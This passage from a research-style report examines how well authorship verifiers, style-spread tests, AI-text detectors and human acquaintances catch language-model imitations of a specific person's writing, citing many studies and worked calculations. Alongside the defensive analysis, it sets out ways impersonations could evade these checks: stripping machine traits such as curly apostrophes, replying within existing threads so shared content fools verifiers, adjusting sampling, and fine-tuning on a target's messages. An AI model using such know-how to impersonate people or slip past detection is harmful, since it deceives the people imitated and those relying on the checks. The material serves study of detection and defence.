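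Some of this correlation may be automatic, because the researchers used the same style embedding for both rankings, and no imitation can be very close to three reviews that are far from each other. They guarded against this problem when testing the effect of topic by measuring topic similarity in other ways, but they didn't guard against it when testing consistency. The study also left out erratic writers, so its results provide little evidence about them.

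If the pattern is real, low variability is likely to be the weakest cue for the people who are easiest to imitate. In the invented office, the standard deviation of semicolon counts was 4.3 for Ellen and 1.2 for Tom. Suppose a model's imitations of either person have a standard deviation of 1. By the earlier formula, a monitor would need about 5 messages from each source to notice the difference for Ellen and about 190 for Tom. The model might vary less when it imitates Tom, which would make the test easier, but none of these studies measured whether a model's variation changes with the person it imitates.

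## How often does authorship verification accept an imitation?

A spread test needs many messages, but authorship verification can judge a single questioned text if it is long enough. Published results vary on how well this works against language models. In one study, the verifier accepted no imitations by three of the six models, while verifiers in other studies accepted nearly every imitation under some conditions. The acceptance rate depends heavily on what the verifier measures and what the researchers asked the model to write about.

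### Three verification methods

The impostors method checks whether a questioned text is closer to Ellen's known texts than to similar texts by other people. These "impostors" are ordinary writers, not people pretending to be her. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, describe how it works:

1. The analyst collects texts by other people, preferably in the same genre.
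2. A program counts features in every text, usually the most common sequences of four characters.
3. The program picks some of these features at random and measures how similar the questioned text is to Ellen's texts and to each impostor's.
4. It repeats the comparison many times with different random features.
5. In the simplest version, the score is the share of rounds in which Ellen's texts are the most similar.

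If Ellen's writing is the closest match in 21 of 25 rounds, the score is 0.84. Someone else's text may share a few of her habits, but it is unlikely to remain closest to hers when the program keeps changing which habits it compares.

The method needs suitable impostor texts. Nini and colleagues cite a test on chat logs in which accuracy was 92% when the impostors were other chat logs, but fell to 54%, close to guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. Topic can also skew the results. The character sequence "f th" occurs in "of the", where it reflects grammar, but also in "grief therapy", where it reflects topic.

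LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues introduced, removes most of the topic first. It replaces content words with grammatical labels, so "can you push the Hendricks payment through" becomes roughly "can you VERB the NOUN NOUN through". *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) lists the remaining steps. The program builds a grammar model from Ellen's masked texts, which estimates how probable each token is after the ones before it. It then builds *r* reference models from random samples of other people's texts. For every token *t* in the questioned text, it compares Ellen's model with each reference model *j*, averages the results, and adds them up:

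λ = Σₜ (1/*r*) Σⱼ ln( *P*(*t* | Ellen's model) / *P*(*t* | reference model *j*) )

Suppose Ellen's model gives "you" a probability of 0.4 after "can", and every reference model gives it 0.2. That token adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total. A token that is half as probable in Ellen's model as in the reference models subtracts the same amount. A positive total favours Ellen as the author. On twelve datasets, LambdaG did better overall than the seven methods Nini and colleagues compared it with, including several neural networks.

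The third method measures the distance between style embeddings. LUAR, the embedding that three of the studies below use, turns a text into 512 numbers. The cosine distance between two embeddings **x** and **y** is

*d* = 1 − (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, apart. The verifier accepts a text if its distance from the known texts is below a threshold. To set this threshold, Gupta and Ishihara took two reviews by each of 2,144 people and an equal number of pairs by different people. They found the distance that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, repeated this ten times with new pairs, and averaged the results to get 0.2648.

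Calibration turns a raw score into a likelihood ratio. The analyst scores many pairs whose authors are known and fits a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a pair has one author from its score. If the analyst used equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, the result is

ln(likelihood ratio) = *a* + *b* × score

Suppose this gives a log ratio of 8 − 30*d* for a LUAR distance *d*. At a distance of 0.20, the log ratio is 2, so the evidence favours Ellen by about 7 to 1. At 0.35, it is −2.5, or about 12 to 1 against her. If all the calibration pairs are human, these odds compare Ellen with another person, not with a model imitating her.

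### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini used emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60. For the tweets, they gave the verifiers 2,000 tokens of known text and 500 of questioned text per person, to match the lengths in the other two collections.

The researchers used four kinds of prompt to have GPT-4o rewrite another person's text. The first was the one-sentence instruction. The second, tree of thoughts, had the model choose among several plans and versions. The third had it first write its own instructions for imitating the target. The fourth told it to act as a specialist in mimicry and listed features to copy, such as punctuation, modal verbs and misspellings.

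Besides LambdaG and LUAR, the six verifiers included a version of the impostors method that scores where the target ranks among the impostors. Another, n-gram tracing, measures how many nine-character sequences two texts share. The last two, STAR and AdHominem, are neural networks that, like LUAR, compare embeddings.

Most of the likelihood ratios favoured a different author. STAR rejected the imitations most strongly, while AdHominem's log ratios were close to zero and so gave little evidence either way. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. No prompt did consistently better than the others, so elaborate prompts gave an impersonator little advantage over a single-sentence one.

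Zeng and Nini also compared how often each verifier rejected imitations with how often it rejected genuine texts by other people. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less often. LUAR and STAR rejected them more often in all three collections. The largest gap was on the Enron emails, where LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher in relative terms for imitations than for genuine texts by other people.

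That figure also implies that LUAR accepted at least 41% of genuine emails by other people. A rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, so its rate for those emails was at most 100/1.69, or 59%. A monitor that relied on LUAR could therefore reject a GPT-4o imitation of Ellen and still accept an email that Tom typed at her desk. N-gram tracing improved by 40% on the same emails, so it rejected at most 71% of the genuine emails by other people.

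The rewriting task may have made the imitations easier to reject. Each one started as a third person's text and may have kept some of that person's grammar, which wouldn't happen if an impersonator had a model write from scratch. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models. But McDowell (2026) tested several models in an undergraduate thesis, *Analyzing the Writing Style of Generative AI when Prompted with Writing Samples*, and likewise found that authorship attribution systems could generally tell the imitations from the author's own writing.

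### Product reviews by newer models

Gupta and Ishihara had six models available in January 2026 imitate their 100 unusually consistent Amazon reviewers. In a simple prompt, they asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words in the same style. In a more detailed one, they also mentioned features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy. The table shows how many imitations fell within the threshold of 0.2648.

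| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini copied sentences from the samples, with around 700 exact matches for each prompt, so a simple search for copied sentences would probably catch many of the imitations that LUAR accepted.

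The study's acceptance rates count 100 reviews per prompt, although its design produced 200. If the rates are based on 200 reviews per model in total, a reported rate of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

The study doesn't report how often a genuine review by another person would pass as the target's, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The average distances for same-author and different-author pairs, 0.197 and 0.371, are 2.46 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.071. The threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations below the different-author average. If the distances follow normal distributions with equal spread, about 7% of pairs by different people would pass. Five of the six models passed less often than that, even though they were imitating the target.

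The threshold was also lenient for these reviewers. It was based on reviewers in general, but Gupta and Ishihara selected only people whose reviews were all less than 0.2648 apart. The six reviews they kept from each person were typically only 0.131 apart. A monitor could set a lower threshold for such people, which would reject more imitations while wrongly rejecting few genuine texts. This would partly offset the advantage an imitator gains from a consistent target. It would also use the person's own within-author spread, even with only one questioned text.

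### Studies in which most imitations passed

*Catch Me If You Can?* reports much higher acceptance rates for some genres. It covers 400 authors and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then asked it to write a text from the summary in that person's style. Two neural verifiers compared the result with the person's original text. On pairs of human texts, these verifiers were right about 88% to 91% of the time.

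Four of the models also wrote texts from the summary alone, without any samples. The table gives the average acceptance rates for those four.

| Genre | Five samples | No samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 96% | 94% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| Forum posts | 61% | 53% |
| Blog posts | 19% | 9% |

The verifiers accepted 85% of the emails by models that had seen none of the person's writing and so could not have been imitating it. This is most likely because the summary passed on the content of the original, and the verifiers treated shared content as evidence of shared authorship. Giving the models samples of the person's writing raised acceptance by only 11 percentage points for emails and less for the other genres.

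Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered acceptance, from 95% to 81% for emails. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of samples shows the model less of how the person's style varies.

A separate attribution test was harder to pass because the program had to choose among all 150 authors in the email collection. It ranked the target in its top five for 60% of GPT-4o's emails and 80% of real ones. Without samples, GPT-4o's figure was 29%, so the samples helped much more here than in verification.

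Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report even closer imitation, using academic essays and five open models. Their verifier combines counts of character sequences with a sentence embedding. It compares a pair's distance *d* with many known pairs and accepts the pair if *S* is greater than *D*, where

*S* = share of same-author pairs that are farther apart than *d*

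*D* = share of different-author pairs that are closer together than *d*

When the prompt contained only statistics about the author's style, the verifier accepted 3% to 7% of the imitations, depending on the model. With one paragraph of the author's writing, it accepted 68% to 95%, and with two paragraphs, 91% to 100%. When the model continued the first half of a real essay, the verifier accepted 97% to 100%.

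Jemama and Kumar trained the verifier on same-author pairs made from the first and last 500 words of one essay, so the two parts shared a topic as well as an author. Because the verifier uses a sentence embedding, it may have learned partly to recognise a shared topic. That would help a model pass when it continues an essay, since it stays on the same topic. This explains the results with one paragraph less well, because that prompt told the model to choose a different topic, though the model may still have stayed in the same field.

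### Why the results disagree

Studies conflict most clearly on GPT-4o's imitations of Enron employees. The verifiers in *Catch Me If You Can?* accepted 96% of them, while most of Zeng and Nini's verifiers tended to reject them. Both studies used the same model and email archive, so the difference must come from the task or the verifiers.

| Study and genre | Content shared with the comparison text | Imitations accepted |
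|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini, emails, messages and tweets | No | Few, but no overall rate |
| Gupta and Ishihara, product reviews | No | 0% to 32.5% |
| *Catch Me If You Can?*, news and emails | Yes | 95% to 97% |
| *Catch Me If You Can?*, forum posts | Yes | 50% to 66% |
| *Catch Me If You Can?*, blog posts | Yes | 17% to 21% |
| Jemama and Kumar, continued essays | Same topic | 97% to 100% |

Verifiers accepted imitations most often when the imitation shared its content with the comparison text. Researchers could measure the effect of shared content by testing whether the verifier also accepts a text that another person wrote from the same summary. Neither study with high acceptance rates included this test.

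Shared content can't be the whole explanation, because the blog imitations had it too and mostly failed. *Catch Me If You Can?* attributes this to informal writing being more varied and harder to imitate. The researchers also trained verifiers separately for each genre, so the blog verifiers may have relied on different cues. Zeng and Nini found a similar pattern across genres, with imitated tweets the easiest to reject and imitated emails the hardest.

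An impersonator who invents a request, such as a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, is working in conditions closer to those in which few imitations passed. An impersonator who replies in an existing conversation can repeat its names and subject matter. If the known texts come from that conversation, a verifier that treats topic as part of style may well accept the reply. Masking content words or choosing known texts on other subjects would reduce this risk.

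### Models released since January 2026

In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 imitate the 81 participants from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. For each participant, the models saw one text the participant had written unaided and the participant's plans for new pieces, such as an apology or a thank-you letter. The researchers compared each imitation with a second unaided text that the model had not seen.

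The table shows the average LUAR similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance.

| Text | Similarity to the participant's second text |
|---|---|
| Draft by o4-mini, without a sample | 0.498 |
| The same draft after the participant edited it | 0.546 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.643 |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.649 |
| The participant's first unaided text | 0.701 |

Both newer models closed more than 70% of the gap between a generic draft and the participant's own writing, and came closer to that writing than the participants did by editing. These results are average similarities, not acceptance rates. Gupta and Ishihara's threshold can't convert them into acceptance rates, because it corresponds to a similarity of 0.735, which the average pair of genuine texts in this study would fail to reach. The imitations were 100 to 200 words long, the genres varied, and short texts give noisier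 embeddings. A monitor with a threshold set on long reviews would reject many of Ellen's genuine short emails.

An impersonator may not need writing samples if the target has published enough online. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. The same model then tried to name the author of each comment. It named the target from at least one imitation for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts where it had already said it was familiar with the user and had identified them from real comments. It did not name the target for any of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognised.

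In this attribution test, the same model wrote and judged the comments, so it may have matched them to its own idea of a person. The result does not show that LambdaG, the impostors method or a human reader would accept the comments. Neither of these 2026 studies reports how often an established verifier accepts the newer models' imitations.

### Wrong person or obvious machine

A verifier can reject an imitation of Ellen because it lacks her habits or because it contains traits that no person's writing has. Zeng and Nini suspect that the second reason explains part of the results for LUAR and STAR. LUAR's low acceptance rate for most models' product reviews also fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the Enron employees' genuine emails were unusually hard to tell apart, because the employees shared a workplace and many topics.

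LambdaG is probably less sensitive than LUAR to traits of machine writing. If a construction is rare in all human writing, Ellen's model and the reference models will all give it a low probability, so the ratio of their probabilities will stay close to 1. LUAR measures the distance between embeddings without this correction, so any unusual trait can increase a text's distance from Ellen's writing. This may be why LambdaG rejected imitations slightly less often than other people's texts, while LUAR rejected them more often.

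If models lose their machine traits, their imitations could pass verification without getting any closer to a person's style. When embeddings have length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so contributions from perpendicular directions add up. Suppose an imitation's differences from Ellen's personal style contribute 0.20 and its machine traits contribute 0.15. The total is 0.35, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.2648 rejects it. A later model with the same stylistic differences but no machine traits would be only 0.20 away, about the usual distance between two reviews by one person, and would pass.

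An imitation can also come close to a person and still be recognisable as machine text. Maier and colleagues trained classifiers on the LUAR embeddings to separate imitations from human writing, and tested them on unseen participants. The AUC was 0.952 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.931 for GPT-5.5. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.880 for GPT-5.5, so much of that result may reflect text length. For Claude, length alone gave 0.517, close to guessing, so the classifier must have used something else in the writing. A classifier trained on either model's imitations also worked on the other's, with AUCs of 0.913 and 0.888.

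Earlier studies also found that imitations can pass authorship verification and still be detectable as AI text, so running a detector alongside a verifier can catch imitations that the verifier accepts. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, the verifiers accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails, but GPTZero labelled only 17% of them as human. In Jemama and Kumar's study, human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5, and the models' texts averaged about 16. Flagging every text with a perplexity of 20 or less would catch about 90% of the models' texts, but also about 15% of the human essays.

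Some machine traits are easy to remove. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on word frequencies to tell the six models and human reviewers apart, and it was right 87% of the time. Its most useful features included "I've", "it's" and "don't", each of which appears twice in their list, probably because some sources used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. An impersonator could erase that difference with find and replace. Including writing samples in the prompt can also make the output look more human. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, this raised the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails that GPTZero labelled as human from 2% to 54%.

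Ordinary AI text still had detectable machine traits in November 2026. Desai and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The study's documents were mostly essays, stories, reviews and articles, not imitations of private individuals, so detection rates for impersonation could be lower.

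A monitor can test why its own verifier rejects imitations. It could have one model write emails as Ellen and as Tom, matched for topic and length, then score both sets against Ellen's known texts. Both sets should have much the same machine traits, so a higher score for the imitations of Ellen would reflect her style. Similar scores would mean that the model had failed to capture her style or that the verifier could not detect it. In that case, rejecting both sets would be little evidence that the verifier could stop a model that wrote more like a human.

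## Do different sampling and prompting remove the signal?

Each of the imitation studies so far used a single sampling setting. Gupta and Ishihara fixed the temperature at 0.7, Zeng and Nini kept the defaults, Alsadhan used a temperature of 1.0, and *Catch Me If You Can?* used 0. An impersonator might recover some of the missing variation by choosing other settings or prompting the model differently. No published study seems to have varied the temperature while a model imitated a particular person.

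*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) is the study nearest to this question. It had GPT-4o imitate news articles at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. The imitations added least to the variety of the news at 0.2 and most at 1.2, but the overall pattern was the same at every setting. At 1.2 the imitations also contained fewer numbers and names. The study measured variety of meaning across many articles, so it provides little evidence about one writer's style.

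The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from how each setting works and from tests on other tasks.

| Setting | What it does | Variability it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Evens out the probabilities of all tokens | Within-text diversity and spread over repeated runs |
| Top-*p* or min-*p* | Removes unlikely tokens | The same two, downwards |
| Repetition penalty | Makes words already used less likely | Within-text diversity |
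| Several answers per request | Lets each answer depend on the earlier ones | Spread among those answers |
| Persona prompt | Describes the writer | Between-author spread |

### Raising the temperature

In the earlier example, preference training made "I hope you're well" about 55 times as likely as "Quick one". A temperature of *T* raises that ratio to the power 1/*T*, so doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 gives

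55^(1/2) ≈ 7.4

If these are the only two openings, the higher temperature lowers the polite one's share of emails only from 98% to 88%. If Ellen uses each opening half the time, no temperature would reproduce her mix, because the polite opening always stays more likely than the other. Even making it just twice as likely would take a temperature of 5.8.

The same temperature applies to every other word in the email, so raising it also makes errors elsewhere more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides possible next tokens into valid ones, which can still lead to an acceptable text, and invalid ones. In a simplified version of its model, each token has a fixed fraction of the probability of the token ranked above it. Suppose only the top two tokens, both sign-offs, are valid. To keep the invalid tokens down to 1%, the fraction has to be one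 tenth, which gives the two sign-offs 90% and 9%. Doubling the temperature changes these to 68% and 22% and raises the invalid tokens' share to 10%. An email with 20 such choices would then have a 12% chance of avoiding every invalid token, down from 82%.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general limit for this kind of distribution. They define diversity as the effective number of different valid texts a model produces, divided by the number possible. If a text has *m* points with more than one valid continuation, and nearly all the output has to be valid, diversity can't be much above 1/2^*m*, which is about a thousandth for ten such points. The proof assumes that the valid tokens all rank above the invalid ones. In the 14 models they examined, valid and invalid tokens were often mixed far down the ranking, which makes the trade-off between validity and diversity worse.

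Random noise also mostly averages out within an email, so it can't easily reproduce the differences between Ellen's emails. Two-fifths of her emails were careful and three-fifths were hurried, which gave her average sentence length a standard deviation of about 9 words from one email to the next. If a model's sentences averaged 14 words and varied independently with a standard deviation of 6, the average sentence length in its ten-sentence emails would have a standard deviation of only 6/√10, or 1.9 words. If a higher temperature doubled the variation in each sentence, this would rise to 3.8. Matching Ellen would take a standard deviation of about 29 words per sentence, so a typical email would mix very short sentences with very long ones, which hers never do.

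This calculation somewhat overstates the problem. An unlikely first word can influence everything after it, so a higher temperature will sometimes make a whole email sound hurried. But nothing ensures that this happens in two-fifths or three-fifths of cases, or when Ellen would be in a hurry.

In tests on ordinary machine text, temperature had little effect on style. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 on their stylistic scales. Shan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 1,000 documents at each of three temperatures, and a classifier using 14 style features was right 82.2% of the time at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0. Zhou and colleagues' detector, trained on text from three temperatures, lost almost no accuracy on text from three others, all between 0.01 and 1.0.

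None of these three tests used a temperature above 1.0, and they measured how machine text differs from human text, so they could have missed a change in how much each author's texts vary. Yun, An and colleagues tested high temperatures in *The Price of Format*, and the models' answers to open-ended requests were still similar in meaning. They attribute part of the similarity to the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model where each turn begins. Changes at inference did not generally reverse the collapse in Olmo 3 either.

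### Cutting off unlikely words

Min-*p* sampling, a newer alternative to top-*p*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the sign-offs at 60%, 30% and 10%, a min-*p* of 0.2 sets the cut-off at 12%, which removes "Best". If the most likely sign-off had only 40%, the cut-off would fall to 8% and more alternatives would remain.

The order of the steps matters too. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tests both orders, and notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first by default. With a temperature of 2 and a top-*p* of 0.9, applying the temperature first changes the sign-offs to 47%, 33% and 19%, and truncation then keeps all three. Truncating first removes "Best", and the temperature then brings the other two to 59% and 41%. Two impersonators could therefore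 use identical settings and get different sign-off habits because their software orders the steps differently.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-*p*, reports better quality and more diversity than with top-*p*, especially at high temperatures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead compared the methods at the settings that gave each one the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. On a scale where higher means more varied in meaning, top-*k* scored 0.33, min-*p* 0.29, and top-*p* 0.25, the same as no cut-off. A filter that limited the first two tokens to those already labelled as valid scored 0.40. Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the ranking of the ordinary methods is uncertain. The filter's score suggests that the models had usable alternatives that probability-based cut-offs did not bring out.

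### Penalising repetition

A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each time the token has already appeared. With a penalty of 0.5, a token that has appeared four times loses 2 points, which divides its odds by about 7.

A penalty on repeated words raises diversity within a text. GPT-4o's imitations were already too diverse in Zeng and Nini's tests, so the penalty would make them differ even more from the real person's writing. It also wouldn't stop the same opening from recurring in every email, because the count of used words normally restarts with each request. Some software also counts the words in the prompt. In that case, the penalty would discourage the model from copying Ellen's samples, but also from using her favourite words.

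### Asking for several answers at once

A model that writes one email per request has no record of what it wrote last time. If it writes five in one go, each can depend on the ones before. Springer and colleagues tested whether this removes the collapse they had found in the story-writing of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They compared three ways of prompting the tuned models:

- **Direct:** ask for one story.
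- **Brainstorm:** have the model list ideas, then write a story from them.
- **Multiple:** ask for 2, 8 or 32 stories in one request, with an instruction to make them different.

The alternatives to direct prompting raised the entropy of the stories' content, and asking for multiple stories raised it most. None brought the tuned models' entropy up to the base models' level. Larger tuned models still wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, except that Llama's entropy stayed roughly constant across model sizes when it wrote multiple stories.

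The same researchers then tried to change the training to prevent the collapse. They built models of three sizes and placed short tags, such as a topic or a location, before each passage of the original training text. During fine-tuning, they excluded the tags from the loss so that the narrow examples would not limit the model's choice of tags. To answer a request, the model draws some tags at random and then writes a text to fit them. The table gives the average entropy of story content.

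| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from the largest model. When that model wrote without drawing tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01, so nearly all the benefit came from making a varied plan before writing. An impersonator can't retrain a commercial chatbot this way. The result also applies only to what the stories are about, and a model could set its stories in many places while writing them all in the same rhythm.

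Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, for example "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, and the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity on poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. In a test on the Tulu 3 models, the base model's diversity score for poems was 45.4%. After preference training, direct prompting scored 10.8%, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Combining Verbalized Sampling with a higher temperature increased diversity further, so the two probably act on different parts of the problem.

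Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list, rather than from asking for probabilities as well. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, direct prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems, where the same three prompts scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) repeated the comparison on simple questions with many right answers. Within 100 answers, a plain request for all the right answers covered 92.4% of them with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%.

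According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapsed model asked for a list tends to spread its answers evenly over the possibilities, which is a drawback for an impersonator. If Ellen strongly favours one of her three sign-offs, imitations requested as a list might use each a third of the time and so vary more than she does.

### Giving the model a persona

Describing one author in the prompt moves all the imitations of that author in the same direction. This can make them differ from imitations of other authors, which raises between-author spread, but there is no reason for it to increase variation among imitations of the same author. When Wilkens gave GPT-5 biographies of imaginary novelists, chapters that shared a biography were much more alike than the set as a whole.

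More detailed style instructions don't reliably bring a model closer to its target either. Gupta and Ishihara's detailed prompt changed the average distance from the samples by less than 0.02 for five of their six models and raised it from 0.447 to 0.532 for the sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast.

Zhang and colleagues combined personas with Verbalized Sampling to simulate real conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to give to charity. The model received the persona of the person being persuaded. Compared with direct prompting with the same personas, this brought the donations and the variety of wording closer to those of the real participants. But the model's replies were still harder to read than theirs, so its average style remained wrong.

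### More variation or the right variation

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide a measure that shows errors in both directions. They compare the chance that two answers from the model match with the chance that two answers from the target population match:

*R* = Σ *q*(*y*)² / Σ *p*(*y*)²

Here *q*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the target's. The model's answers vary too little if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1. The table applies the ratio to Ellen's sign-offs.

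| Source | "Thanks" | "Cheers" | "Best" | Chance of a match | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | 1 |
| Collapsed model | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| Even spread | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Wrong favourites | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.46 | 1 |

Both kinds of error occur in practice. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small tuned models against human survey answers, and three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The researchers also prove that the two match probabilities can differ by at most √KL(*p* ‖ *q*), so a model close enough to the target must have nearly the right amount of variety. But having the right amount of variety doesn't make a model close to the target, since the model in the last row varies exactly as much as Ellen and would still be easy to tell from her.

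A monitor should therefore look for too much variation as well as too little. The need to check for too much is clearest for diversity within a text. In Shan and colleagues' collection, machine-written documents had an average lexical diversity two standard deviations above the human average.

The earlier formula for within-author spread already covers both unusually low and unusually high spread. With 20 known and 20 questioned messages, a test at the 5% level flags a set whose standard deviation is less than 0.64 or more than 1.57 times the person's. Checking ten independent style measures this way would flag 40% of genuine sets on at least one of them. Widening the limits to roughly 0.53 and 1.90 would bring that back to about 5%, but the monitor would miss more imitations.

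The monitor can also check which features vary together. Ellen's hurried emails might combine short sentences with no greeting and no semicolons. A higher temperature could make each feature vary more but weaken the links between them. This check needs a lot of data too. With 20 messages from each source, it would reliably detect only a large difference, such as a correlation between two features of 0.8 in Ellen's emails and about 0.1 in the imitations.

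## How well do the checks hold against an imitator that adapts?

Most of the imitators tested so far had a few samples of the person's writing and no information about the check they would face. An impersonator could instead train a model on years of the person's messages, or revise a text using results from a verifier. Some checks fail badly against these methods, while others perform almost as well as before.

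### Hiding an author and imitating one

An imitator has to come close to one particular style, whereas someone rewriting a text to hide its author can move away from that author's style in any direction. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) defines both tasks by the distance between the new text and the author's known texts. The goal is a large distance when hiding the author and a small one when imitating them.

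In the product reviews, hiding an author is much easier than impersonating a chosen person. By the earlier estimate for Gupta and Ishihara's threshold, a rewrite that sounded like a random other reviewer would hide its author about 93% of the time but pass as a chosen person only about 7% of the time.

A person's style is also a combination of habits, most of them ordinary. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber, whose manifesto shared twelve words and phrases, including "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", with Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Kaczynski could have weakened the match by dropping a few of them, but an impersonator would have had to notice and use most of them.

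Nguyen and colleagues found that when one model worked on another's output, hiding an author's style tended to beat imitating it, although repeated rounds of imitation restored part of the original style. Their evidence is weak, because each model's imitations scored only 0.01 higher on their measure of shared vocabulary than its attempts to hide the author.

In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) had language models strategically rewrite texts to mislead one accurate authorship verifier. The maximum success rates were 92% for hiding the original author's identity and 78% for imitating another author. Simple prompting was far less successful at imitation, and mostly failed in the tests by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara.

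Strategy may explain some of that gap, but so may the use of a "maximum", which reports only the most successful case. The typical rate could be much lower, and a different verifier might have rejected the same texts. Picking the best result also favours results inflated by luck. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of an attack on 50 texts each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The best of the 20 will typically score about 73%.

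A verifier that performs well on average could still barely protect a few people, so a monitor should also measure how well its verifier protects each person. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attempts to hide authors worked well for one group of people and poorly for another. When a Llama model rewrote one user's texts, a verifier's score fell from 1.00 to 0.14, but for another user it fell only from 0.99 to 0.71. When GPT-4 rewrote the first user's texts, the score stayed above 0.9.

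### Fooling people

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could fool people who knew the person being imitated. The 114 participants held three-minute text chats with one of 12 acquaintances or with a model posing as that acquaintance, then judged which it was. Some models worked from a sample chat in the prompt, while others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the person's messages. Most also had a "memory", a store of facts drawn from old messages.

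| Who was chatting | Judged to be the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, 500 training examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama, full training set, no memory | 42% |
| Llama, full training set, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

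Fine-tuning on the full set made a clear difference. Memory added only two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

Participants took the real person for a machine in 29% of chats (last row), which matters as much as the 44%. A verdict of "human" was only 1.6 times as likely for the real person as for the best imitator, so it is weak evidence that the chat is with the real person. Close friends and siblings who rarely texted the person were often fooled, while frequent texters and people with more experience of AI did better.

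Prompted models were recognizable because they were too polished and enthusiastic, and fine-tuned ones because they sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion mid-conversation. A test for low variability would miss these shifts, since they are a kind of excess variation. Questions about current events or the person's surroundings consistently exposed the models, which had no live information. An agent that can search the web and read the person's calendar could answer many such questions.

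*IMPersona* did not run the chats through an authorship verifier, and its results can't show how well one would perform. People respond to what someone knows and how the conversation flows, while a verifier measures habits of wording that readers seldom notice. Three minutes of chat would also give most verifiers too little text.

### Training on the person's own writing

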